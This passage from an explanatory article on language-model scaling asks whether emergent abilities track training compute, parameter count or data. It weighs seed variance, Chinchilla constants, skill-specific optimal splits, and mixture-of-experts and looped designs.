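The average rises smoothly, but a researcher with one run per size has a 55% chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes from then on. This looks like a threshold, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. The researcher has about a 4% chance of seeing all five runs succeed, with scores that climb evenly from 30% to 90%. In most of the remaining cases, the curve goes up and down.

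In Zhao and colleagues' counting experiment, performance jumped sharply with model size when the models were trained with seed 93, but improved almost in a straight line with seed 205, using the same data and settings. The seed number has no significance of its own, because one seed produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws.

One abrupt change in the addition experiment remained even with more seeds. No run succeeded until the models had at least three layers, or at least two heads per layer, and then a group of highly successful runs appeared at once. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task. This size was smaller than the one at which most runs succeeded, so someone with a single run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

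### Do full language models behave this way?

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models from scratch many times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using up to 80 seeds per setting. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the smaller models split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The larger models all scored around 25% or higher.

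The models near zero did worse than guessing because they hadn't relearned to answer in multiple-choice format, so the experiment is better evidence about learning the format than about knowledge of law or chemistry. It also started from pretrained models. Still, the seeds also split on the MMLU answer loss, while their ordinary training loss varied smoothly within a single group. Runs with similar training loss can therefore differ a lot on a particular task.

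In another experiment, most larger models scored higher than smaller ones, but some scored much lower. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on artificial English sentences that fit two rules for turning statements into questions: move the main auxiliary verb (correct), or move the first one (wrong). On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule every time.

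### Abrupt learning within one training run

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for when an ability appears during training. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Pythia's developers released checkpoints, or saved copies, of each model from many stages of training.

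Each test was a single passage with one correct next token. In the copying task, for example, the passage contained a string of digits followed by the same string with its last digit missing. The researchers counted the ability as present once the model gave the correct token a higher probability than any other token, and searched the checkpoints for the first one where this happened.

That rule is another all-or-nothing score, so a sudden appearance under it alone would prove little. Baherwani and colleagues also plotted the probability of the right token, which is continuous. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The step at which this happened varied widely between seeds. Some of the smallest models never learned to copy, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million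 did. Larger models learned earlier on average, and the same broad pattern held on three other tasks, such as continuing a numbered list.

"Earlier" here means after fewer training steps, and so after less text, but not necessarily after less compute, because each step takes more operations in a larger model. A 410-million-parameter model that learned a task in half as many steps as a 160-million-parameter model would still have used about 1.3 times as much compute to learn it.

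The abrupt rise also doesn't imply that scores on whole benchmarks will rise abruptly. Even within the copying task, different passages became solvable at different steps. A score averaged over thousands of questions could rise smoothly while the model learned each one suddenly.

### Patching attention patterns

To find out what changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one just before it. They ran the later checkpoint on the test passage and recorded each head's attention pattern, which is how much weight the head gave to each earlier token. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same passage, with its parameters unchanged, but made one of its heads use the recorded pattern. This is a form of activation patching.

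They did this for each head in turn, measured the change in the correct token's probability, and picked the 16 heads with the largest effect. Patching those heads together closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. A single head was not enough; copying a string, for example, required one head that attended to the preceding token and another that found the earlier occurrence and copied from it.

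So the earlier checkpoint could already do nearly everything the task required except draw information from the right places. This is good causal evidence, but it has limits. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same passage they used to demonstrate the result, and the two checkpoints were close together in training, so most other parts of the model would have been similar anyway. Across different copying passages in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads overlapped only partly, though nearly five times as much as chance would predict. The models are also small and the tasks simple.

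The researchers tested the idea more directly on artificial tasks, where they knew the right attention pattern in advance. In one task, each output bit depended on whether the sum of certain input bits was odd or even. When each output depended on 8 of 16 input bits, an ordinary transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention toward the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Longer inputs made the right pattern much harder to find.

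More heads helped because each head is another chance to find the pattern, which may explain why larger models learn sooner. But extra layers hurt on this task. Models with one layer reliably learned an easier version in which each output depended on 3 bits, while models with 8 or 12 layers could not learn it in 10,000 steps, despite using far more compute.

### A fixed point or a rising probability

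When testers score an ability all-or-nothing, compute can't explain the part of the apparent threshold that comes from answer length and test size. It can still explain the gradual improvement underneath. That is enough for the budget claim, since the GPT-3 models got better at arithmetic with scale under every scoring method.

When some runs learn an ability and others don't, compute would have to explain the probability that a run learns it. A weaker threshold claim could still hold if half of runs have the ability by about the same number of FLOPs, regardless of how developers divide the compute budget between parameters and data. Testing this would require training many seeds at several such divisions of the same budget, which neither Zhao and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues did.

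Some of Zhao and colleagues' results count against even the weaker form. On the counting task, one-layer models failed on long sequences at every width, however much compute the extra width added. In four-layer models, the chance of success fell over part of the range as width increased, then rose again. Layers and heads affected success in ways that a total count of operations does not reflect.

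Chance may also explain the comparison in the survey that is hardest to explain by compute, in which a GPT-3 model succeeded at arithmetic and a LaMDA model failed with almost identical compute. If runs at that budget had a 50% chance of success, two runs would have different outcomes half the time. We don't know whether this happened, because the survey has only one run of each model, and the experiments with many seeds used far smaller models.

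## At equal compute, does the split between parameters and data matter?

Two training runs with equal compute can produce models with different abilities by chance, or because their developers split the compute differently between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher suggests that this split matters, but DeepMind also changed the optimiser and the tokenizer. The Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the split should affect loss, and later experiments examined particular skills.

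### One loss, many model sizes

Suppose we want a model with a loss of 2.2 nats. The target is only an illustration, and no known ability begins there. With the published constants, we need values of N and D that satisfy:

2.2 = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Subtracting 1.69 leaves 0.51 nats for the parameter and data terms together. With 6 billion parameters, the parameter term is 0.19, so the data term can be at most 0.32. Meeting that limit takes about 130 billion tokens, and 6ND gives the compute. The table repeats the calculation for other model sizes.

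| Parameters | Parameter term | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 0.53 | no amount is enough | – |
| 0.5 billion | 0.45 | 44 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 1.5 billion | 0.31 | 660 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
| 6 billion | 0.19 | 130 billion | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| 32 billion | 0.11 | 56 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |

Reaching a loss of 2.2 takes the least compute, 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with about 3.5 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Any model with about 1.1 to 23 billion parameters can reach it with at most twice that compute. So over this twentyfold range of sizes, training compute alone predicts fairly well whether a model reaches this loss.

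Outside that range, compute soon becomes a poor guide to loss. The model with 0.5 billion parameters needs about 30 times as much compute as the most efficient one. As a model shrinks, its parameter term takes up more of the 0.51 nats, and each halving of what is left for the data term multiplies the tokens needed by about 12. At 0.3 billion parameters, the parameter term alone is 0.53, so no amount of text is enough to reach the target. Similarly, no model, however large, can reach 2.2 with fewer than about 24 billion tokens.

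If an ability appeared at exactly this loss, the threshold claim would be roughly right for models near the best split but badly wrong for the others. Even with a thousand times the compute of the 6-billion-parameter model, the smallest model in the table would still lack the ability.

Real models can be far from the best split. By the published formula, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, would have a loss of about 2.05. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 700 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with a ninth of the compute. This ratio is rough because the formula's constants come from DeepMind's text and training methods, not Qwen's. Still, ranking today's small, heavily trained models by FLOPs could be quite misleading.

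### How reliable are the constants?

To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from a guess and adjusts it to fit the formula to the training runs. They repeated this from a grid of 4,500 starting guesses, whose limits and spacing *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls "entirely heuristic", and kept the best result. The algorithm stopped too early, as one of the team later confirmed.

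*Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication, recovered data on 240 usable runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published plot, then ran the fit to completion. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs at 6 billion parameters, 7.7 × 10²¹ at 32 billion and 1.4 × 10²² at 1.5 billion. The model with 0.5 billion parameters now never reaches that loss, because doing so requires at least about 0.8 billion.

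The compute needed at the best split hardly changes, falling from 4.3 to 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but the extra compute needed at a poor split changes much more. With the published constants, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs less compute than the 32-billion one to reach a loss of 2.2, but with the new constants it needs nearly twice as much as the larger model. The new constants also put the best split for this loss at about 21 tokens per parameter instead of 58, which is much closer to how DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

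Even rounding the constants changes how much compute a model is estimated to need. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, but a comment in their paper's source file gives 0.2849. With the unrounded constants, the 6-billion-parameter model needs 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs instead of 4.7 × 10²¹.

Most of the table also lies outside the range of the reconstructed runs. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), those runs have between 57 million and 16.2 billion parameters and at most 318 billion tokens. Only the row for 6 billion parameters falls within those limits. The row for 0.5 billion parameters requires 44 trillion tokens, about 140 times the maximum in any of the runs. The "never" for the smallest model depends on the equation's assumption that no amount of text can reduce the parameter term.

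There is some doubt about how many parameters the original models had. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* compares the published counts with counts calculated from the models' dimensions and finds differences of up to 15.2%. Switching between them barely changes the fitted constants or the best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Deliberately shifting every count up or down by the same, larger amount had a greater effect, producing values from 0.20 to 0.48 for α, which controls how quickly the parameter term grows as models shrink.

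So the individual figures are uncertain, especially for small models. The general shape is much better supported, because it also appeared in Hoffmann and colleagues' IsoFLOP runs, which don't rely on the formula.

### Knowledge questions and code

The calculation so far treats ability as depending on one average loss, but the best split might depend on what we want the model to do. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply a best size of 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text and 73 billion on another. This early hint is hard to interpret because they used a different method for each number, and the choice of method alone could account for most of the gap.

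Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether the split matters in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, a study done at Meta. They ran IsoFLOP comparisons at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on 19 datasets, nine of knowledge questions and ten of code.

The knowledge questions were meant to test what a model had memorised. One of the sources, SQuAD, normally supplies a passage that contains the answer, so the researchers removed the passage. They also left out the MMLU subjects that seemed to require reasoning. The code tasks included writing short functions, writing tests and fixing bugs in real software projects.

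The researchers measured answer loss, the usual loss calculated only on the tokens of the correct answer, rather than counting right and wrong answers. For each dataset and compute budget, they plotted answer loss against model size, fitted a parabola and took the model size at its lowest point as the best. They formed their hypothesis on nine datasets and checked it on the ten they had held back.

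As a baseline, the researchers used the best model size for predicting general text, according to Meta's earlier scaling law for Llama 3. On every knowledge dataset, the best model was larger than this baseline and so saw less text. On every code dataset, it was smaller and saw more. The extra size helped with knowledge most at the lower compute budgets. For one code dataset, SWE-bench, the best size at the two lowest budgets was smaller than any model they trained, and they left it out of their averages.

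The Llama 3 line is an imperfect basis for comparison because Meta measured it on other models and on an unreleased validation set. But the contrast between knowledge and code doesn't depend on that line, since both results come from the same set of models.

This makes it hard to explain abilities by compute alone. Suppose two models have the same compute budget, and both are larger than the best size for code but smaller than the best size for knowledge. According to Roberts and colleagues' curves, the larger model is better at knowledge questions and the smaller one is better at code. Their compute is equal, so it can't explain either difference, and it makes little sense to ask which model is more able overall.

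### Testing whether the training text is responsible

In the original training mix, about 58% of the documents were rich in facts and 20% were code. This imbalance alone might explain why the best sizes differed. To test this, Roberts and colleagues made nine more mixes, varying the share of factual text between 22% and 85% in some and the share of code between 11% and more than 80% in others. They trained 16 models on each mix, all at the lowest budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

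As the share of relevant text in the data mix rose, answer loss fell and the best model became larger. Adding enough code to the mix reduced answer loss on code by more than moving up to the next compute budget with the original mix did.

But the training mix explained only part of the difference between the two skills. The researchers compared them at equal shares of relevant text, for example testing knowledge after training on 40% factual text and code after training on 40% code. Knowledge still required a larger model, and the best model size for knowledge grew faster as the share increased. The best sizes for the two skills matched when the training text contained a little over twice as much code as factual text.

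Roberts and colleagues suspect that code is easier to compress than facts. A rule of Python's syntax applies to millions of programs, whereas knowing one country's capital doesn't help with the next, so a model needs more parameters to hold many facts. They found a further hint of this in datasets that cover many programming languages, most of them rarer than Python, which did better with larger models than Python-only datasets did. But they hadn't planned that comparison and couldn't check it on the held-out datasets.

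The mixes provide weaker evidence than the original experiment. Factual text is harder to identify than code, and the results for knowledge were noisier. Also, 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs is about one fifty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Repeating the test at every compute budget would have meant training well over 1,000 more models, which the researchers could not afford.

### How much the best size moves

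Developers usually choose a model's size by its loss on a validation set, which is text kept out of training. Roberts and colleagues compared three such sets, two of web pages and one of code. At the lowest compute budget, the size with the lowest loss on web pages was up to almost 50% larger than the size with the lowest loss on code, depending on the mix of training data. With the original mix, the difference was over 30% at the lowest budget and more than 10% at each of the three highest.

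A 50% error in model size has little effect on average loss when the model is near the best split. By the published Chinchilla formula, a model with 50% more parameters than the best one needs only about 5% more compute to reach the same loss. The penalty on a single skill could be larger, but a shift of this size still looks more like a correction to the compute view than a refutation of it. Roberts and colleagues also cite Meta's finding that the curves get flatter at higher budgets, which would make the split matter less for big models.

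They suggest that the split could still matter for accuracy. Where accuracy rises steeply as answer loss falls, a small difference in loss between two splits could produce a large difference in accuracy. They left this for others to test.

The study doesn't show where any ability emerges, because it measured only answer loss and its largest budget was only about a quarter of the smallest at which any model in the 2022 survey's list of thresholds succeeded. If a knowledge ability and a coding ability each appeared at some fixed answer loss, the compute needed for each would depend on the split, and the best split for one would waste compute on the other. That would be evidence against a single threshold in FLOPs, though the compute needed might vary by only a small factor among models with sensible splits.

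### What public models suggest

Training hundreds of models is expensive, so other researchers have tried to find the best splits from models that already exist. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, collected scores for 30 model families on 12 benchmarks from public leaderboards. They assumed that a few underlying skills determine all the scores, and that each skill depends on size and data like this:

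skill = family efficiency + a·log N + b·log D + c·(log N × log D)

The family efficiency covers everything else that a family's models share, such as the quality of their training text. If compute were all that mattered within a family, a and b in the formula would be equal and c would be zero, because log N + log D equals the logarithm of compute minus a constant.

Maia Polo and colleagues found that the skill they call "Reasoning", which covers mathematics, hard science questions and logic puzzles, depended mainly on model size. "Knowledge", which covers school science and common sense, depended strongly on both size and tokens. They included the last term in the formula because the benefit of extra size seemed to depend on the data. On two hard benchmarks, scores barely rose with size in the Pythia family, which was trained on relatively little text, but rose steeply in Qwen2, which was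 trained on much more.

Some of the same researchers later studied a larger collection of 285 models in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025). They used the same formula but tied each skill to one benchmark. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a was 0.43 and b was 0.77, so tokens seemed to matter more. For HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to an everyday description, a was 0.84 and b was 0.38. Both gaps are large compared with their standard errors. For BBH, a set of logic and language puzzles, size seemed to matter more, but the gap was too small to be sure.

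Both studies then worked out the best split for a range of budgets, including 10²¹ FLOPs. The last row shows the Chinchilla formula's result for comparison.

| Source | Skill | Best size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues | "Reasoning" | 0.93 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | "Knowledge" | 0.16 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues | MATH | 0.07 billion | 2.39 trillion |
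| Cai and colleagues | HellaSwag | 1.12 billion | 0.15 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues | BBH | 1.12 billion | 0.15 trillion |
| Chinchilla formula | average loss | 1.8 billion | 0.09 trillion |

The two studies contradict each other. In *Sloth*, the skill that includes mathematics did best with more parameters, and the skill that includes HellaSwag did best with more text. Cai and colleagues found the reverse for mathematics and HellaSwag. They write that their results align with Roberts and colleagues' finding that question answering needs parameters and reasoning needs tokens. The results match only loosely, because HellaSwag tests common sense more than memorised facts, and BBH largely tests reasoning.

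The splits themselves deserve little trust. Both teams considered only the range of model sizes and token counts found in real models, and the best split for every skill in the table was at a limit of that range. This is partly a consequence of the formula. If c is zero, the skill changes at a constant rate as model size increases along a fixed budget, so the best split is always at one end. Only a positive c can produce a best size in the middle, and Cai and colleagues' estimates of c for MATH and BBH were indistinguishable from zero. At 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, *Sloth*'s best model for "Knowledge" has 160 million parameters and is trained on 6 trillion tokens. By the published Chinchilla formula, a model that small could never reach a loss below about 2.35, while a larger one could reach 2.2 with less compute.

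A more basic problem is that these studies are observational. The researchers didn't choose the models' sizes and token counts, and developers who use more text often improve the text and the training methods too. Because the number of tokens often doesn't vary within a family, much of the information about tokens comes from comparing families. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate each family's efficiency separately, while Cai and colleagues treat it as a random draw unrelated to how much text the family used. If newer families have both more tokens and better mathematical text, Cai and colleagues could overestimate the effect of the number of tokens by including gains that came from the text's content. This might explain some of the disagreement, though neither team tested it. Roberts and colleagues chose the splits themselves and held the training text and method fixed, so their result is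 much better evidence that the best split depends on the skill.

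## Do parameters matter apart from the compute they cost?

Roberts and colleagues could make a model larger at a fixed compute budget only by training it on less text, so their experiments can't show what extra parameters do on their own. Mixture-of-experts models and looped models allow a cleaner test. A mixture-of-experts model leaves some of its parameters idle for each token, and these add almost nothing to training compute. A looped model runs the same layers several times, which adds compute without adding parameters.

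### How the two designs work

In each layer of an ordinary transformer, a feed-forward network processes the output of the attention heads at each position separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, known as experts, and a small router that chooses between them. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure:

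1. The router multiplies its input for the token by a matrix, which gives every expert a score.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The others do nothing for this token.
3. It turns the k scores into weights that add up to 1. If the top two scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results.

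Developers train the router along with the rest of the model. They usually add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, because otherwise the router may send nearly every token to the same few.

A looped model passes a token through a block of layers, then repeatedly feeds the output back into the same block before making its prediction. Four layers looped six times do as many operations as 24 different layers but have a sixth of the parameters.

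Suppose an ordinary model has 2 billion parameters, half of them in feed-forward networks. (This excludes the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back.) If we replace each feed-forward network with 16 experts of half its size, the experts have 8 billion parameters and the whole model has 9 billion. If each token uses two experts in each layer, the model still uses only 2 billion parameters per token, which are called its active parameters.

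| Design | Total parameters | Parameters used per token, counting repeats | FLOPs for 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 24 layers | 2 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 16 experts, 2 active | 9 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 64 experts, 2 active | 33 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 0.33 billion | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The largest model in the table has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but all four use the same amount of text and, ignoring the router's small share, the same compute. If compute were the whole explanation, all four should have the same abilities.

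### Lower loss at the same compute

Models with different parameter counts can reach different losses with the same training compute. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, ran IsoFLOP comparisons on mixture-of-experts models, varying the model size and the share of experts that stay idle. At every budget, loss was lower when a larger share of experts was idle. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in a new set of runs at five budgets.

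Part of this gain comes from training on more text, because a model with fewer active parameters does less work per token and can process more tokens with the same compute. But when Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, leaving too many idle could make the loss worse. And although the extra parameters add almost no FLOPs, they still take up memory, and they can increase the traffic between chips, which Abnar and colleagues did not count.

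### Why facts need parameters

We can measure how much a model has memorised by adding up the bits it has stored about many random facts. For example, a birthday picked at random from 365 days contains log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information. If a trained model gives the right day a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored about 7.5 bits.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, estimates from controlled datasets that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both this figure and a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues, so the number depends somewhat on the measurement method.

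A model with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) possible versions, so it can't store more than cW bits of arbitrary information. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much trained models actually store and found 2 bits per parameter. This held even with 8-bit parameters, for which 2 bits is a quarter of the theoretical maximum.

This storage limit gives a clear reason to expect parameter thresholds. If a test required knowing 2 billion bits of facts, a model would need about a billion parameters at the measured rate of 2 bits per parameter, and no amount of extra training would let a much smaller model pass. Wei and colleagues had suggested something similar, but without numbers.

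Parameters that a mixture-of-experts model leaves idle on a given input should still add to its capacity to store facts, because it can keep different facts in different experts. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for one-layer models that memorise an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n random sequences. An ordinary transformer needs roughly n parameters and uses all of them for each sequence. A mixture-of-experts model needs about as many in total but can use far fewer for each sequence, because each expert can memorise a small share of the sequences. For a million sequences, a width of 100 and 100 experts, the paper's formula gives about 20,000 active parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

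The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist. To see whether training finds them, Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models on made-up phone books with between 100,000 and 3 million entries, then looked for the largest book each model could recite with at least 90% accuracy. That size depended on the total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One model with 42 million active parameters could recite a larger book than an ordinary model with ten times as many.

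They found the same with real text. They trained a series of 20-layer models on 63 billion tokens each and tested them on factual questions, including trivia questions from TriviaQA. Mixture-of-experts models scored about as well as ordinary models with the same total parameters, despite having far fewer active ones. Since every model saw the same amount of text, training a model with fewer active parameters took proportionally less compute. So models trained with very different amounts of compute had much the same knowledge, which is strong evidence that compute isn't the explanation for this kind of ability.

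However, a model may not use all of its capacity. Nakamura and colleagues trained a 16-expert model on 125 billion tokens, then trained the same design on a trillion. The TriviaQA score rose from 28% to 54% with the same number of parameters, so something other than size was evidently limiting the model in the first run.

### When more experts make mathematics worse

The results differ for reasoning tasks. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a one-layer mixture-of-experts model needs a minimum width to tell whether a two-step path connects two points in a network, no matter how many experts it has. The experts receive only what attention passes on, so if attention is too narrow to carry the necessary information about the network, no expert can recover it. An ordinary model that is wide enough can solve the problem, and it can be wider than a mixture-of-experts model with the same total parameters.

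Models in use have dozens of layers, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. But when Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models to find the shortest path in networks of 50 points, accuracy rose with the number of active parameters, and adding experts helped little. On mathematics and common-sense benchmarks, their mixture-of-experts models did worse than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters.

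The ordinary models had many more active parameters and saw the same amount of text, so they also used much more compute. We would expect this result if reasoning depended on compute alone, so it doesn't show that experts are bad for reasoning.

Nakamura and colleagues varied the number of parameters separately from compute and data. They trained 16-layer models on 125 billion tokens of text, over half of it mathematics, science and reference works. Each layer had 8 to 256 experts, of which 2 to 16 were active. For a given width and number of active experts, adding experts increased the number of idle parameters but didn't change the text or, apart from the router, the compute.

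As the total number of parameters grew, training loss kept falling, and scores kept rising on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending. But scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a variant called GSM-Plus often rose at first and then fell. Extra experts still helped with mathematics when few parameters were active, but when many were active, models with a smaller share of idle experts did better. The same pattern appeared on two programming tests, in new models trained mostly on Python code.

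Among models trained with the same compute on the same text, some were better at mathematics than others, and the better ones had fewer parameters. This is a problem for both compute and parameters as explanations of emergent abilities.

The researchers tested several other explanations for the decline, but it remained when they removed GSM8K's training questions and synthetic problems based on them, and when they used each model's most common answer from 128 attempts at a question. It also remained after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, although that result changed somewhat when they removed the GSM8K material.

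### A peak at 20 tokens per parameter?

Nakamura and colleagues summarise their results by the number of training tokens per parameter, counting inactive parameters too. Scores on factual questions kept improving as this ratio fell, while reasoning scores peaked near 20. This peak is quite different from Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which minimises loss in ordinary models, where every parameter is active. In Nakamura and colleagues' models, loss kept falling past the reasoning peak.

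It's also unclear whether reasoning depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters or just on the number of parameters. Every model in the main experiment saw 125 billion tokens, so the ratio changed only when the number of parameters did. The peak in reasoning at 20 tokens per parameter was therefore also a peak at about 6 billion parameters. Distinguishing the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with different amounts of text.

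The trillion-token run is a small step in that direction. It multiplied the ratio by eight, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 32% to 36%, so a high ratio isn't harmful when it comes from extra text. The gain was small for eight times the compute. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the extra text being mostly general web pages with little mathematics.

Their intuition for the peak is that each expert learns from less text when there are more experts. If 2 of 8 experts are active, an expert processes 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens on average. If 2 of 256 are active, it processes about 1 billion, which may be enough to store some facts but too little to learn a general method.

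At the same ratio, models with more active experts were also better at reasoning. Using more active experts takes more training compute, so this result fits the compute view well.

### Why some tasks need depth

A count of FLOPs might also not be enough because some tasks need several steps in sequence. One way to add 32 numbers is to add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. This takes five rounds, and no round can begin until the previous one has finished. A transformer's layers also work one after another, so a model with few layers has few rounds before it must answer. Wider layers and extra experts let it do more in each round but don't add rounds. This may be why Zhao and colleagues' one-layer models failed at counting long sequences at every width.

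If each round repeats the same operation, a model could reuse the same parameters every time, as looped models do. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove that looped models can perform a generalised form of addition, and follow a chain of references through a text, in close to the fewest possible rounds. Like the memorisation proof, this shows what a model could do with the right parameters.

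In another experiment, models were trained to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers and give the answer directly. With 32 numbers, a one-layer model got 0.0% right. The same layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, nearly as good as 12 separate layers, which got 100%. The ability appeared without any added parameters, so large models, which can usually add, may not need their size to do it. But the looped model used 12 times as much compute per token as the single layer, so compute could still explain the difference. Separating the effect of depth from that of compute would also require testing a single layer wide enough to use the same compute as the looped model.

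Depth limits a model most when it has to answer immediately. If it can first write out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought), each token it writes gives it another pass through its layers. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can imitate chain-of-thought, with one loop for each written step.

### Looping on real text

Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The table shows average scores, in percent, for a small model, the same model with looping, and a 24-layer model with a billion parameters. In the last column, the model has to work out a variable's value from a short list of assignments such as "a=1, c=a".

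| Model | Facts from memory | Questions about a given text | Mathematics word problems | Tracing variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

The looped model and the 24-layer model used about the same compute. Looping closed 52% of the gap between the four-layer model and the 24-layer model on recalling facts and 77% on mathematics. On tracing variables, the looped model outscored the 24-layer model. This fits the idea that recalling facts depends more on parameters and reasoning more on compute. But an ordinary eight-layer model scored 6.3% on facts, so looping four layers helped there about as much as doubling their number.

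In a further experiment, Saunshi and colleagues kept all 24 layers but pushed each group of four to resemble the next during training. The number of parameters, the training text and the loss stayed almost the same. A strong push raised the mathematics score from 29.3% to 36.4% and the variable-tracing score from 47.5% to 57.2%. A weaker push lowered the variable-tracing score to 42.5%, so these scores may be quite noisy. If the gains are real, neither compute nor the number of parameters can explain them.

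Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried looping at a much larger scale in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run their layers four times, and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They report that the two models match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Counting repeats, however, the Ouro models use up to 5.6 and 10.4 billion parameters per token, so they save parameters but not compute per token. The comparison models also had different training data.

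Their small experiments are more informative because the researchers controlled what the models learned. In one, models memorised made-up biographies with details such as birth date, university and employer. Looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not increase capacity.

In the other experiment, models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions without writing out intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, a model with three layers scored 11%, the same three layers looped four times scored 92%, and a model with 12 separate layers scored 35%. The 12-layer model had enough capacity for the task, because it could have copied the looped model exactly by repeating the same three layers four times. The difference in scores must therefore come from what the models learned in training.

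Looping may therefore help a model use the facts it already has. On MMLU, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, the smaller Ouro model scores 41% after one loop and 67% after four. Some of that difference arises because the researchers trained the model to use four loops. With eight, its score drops to 64%.

### How firm is the line between knowledge and reasoning?

Researchers don't always agree on which tests measure reasoning and which measure memorisation. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues use it to measure memorisation. Most benchmarks require some of both, and the cleanest results come from artificial tasks such as phone books and nested sums.

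Studies similarly disagree about models with the same training loss. Jelassi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models knew more facts than ordinary models with the same loss, and reasoned about equally well. Abnar and colleagues found that the two kinds of model knew about as much, but that ordinary models were better at reading comprehension, which they suspect is because ordinary models do more computation per token. Nakamura and colleagues also found that knowledge depended only on the loss, but that models with more idle experts were worse at mathematics. All three results suggest that idle parameters favour knowledge over reasoning, but they differ on whether models with the same loss know more or reason worse when they have more idle parameters.

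*Parcae* (2026) reports that looped models can match ordinary models up to twice their size, and that the best way to use a larger compute budget is to increase the number of loops and the amount of training text together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by contrast, uses a model's factual knowledge to estimate its undisclosed parameter count.

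## Do abilities appear after a set amount of data?

If neither compute nor the number of parameters determines when an ability appears, the amount of training text may. One basic skill fits this idea well, because transformers of very different sizes learn to continue patterns from earlier in a passage after training on roughly the same number of tokens.

### How induction heads work

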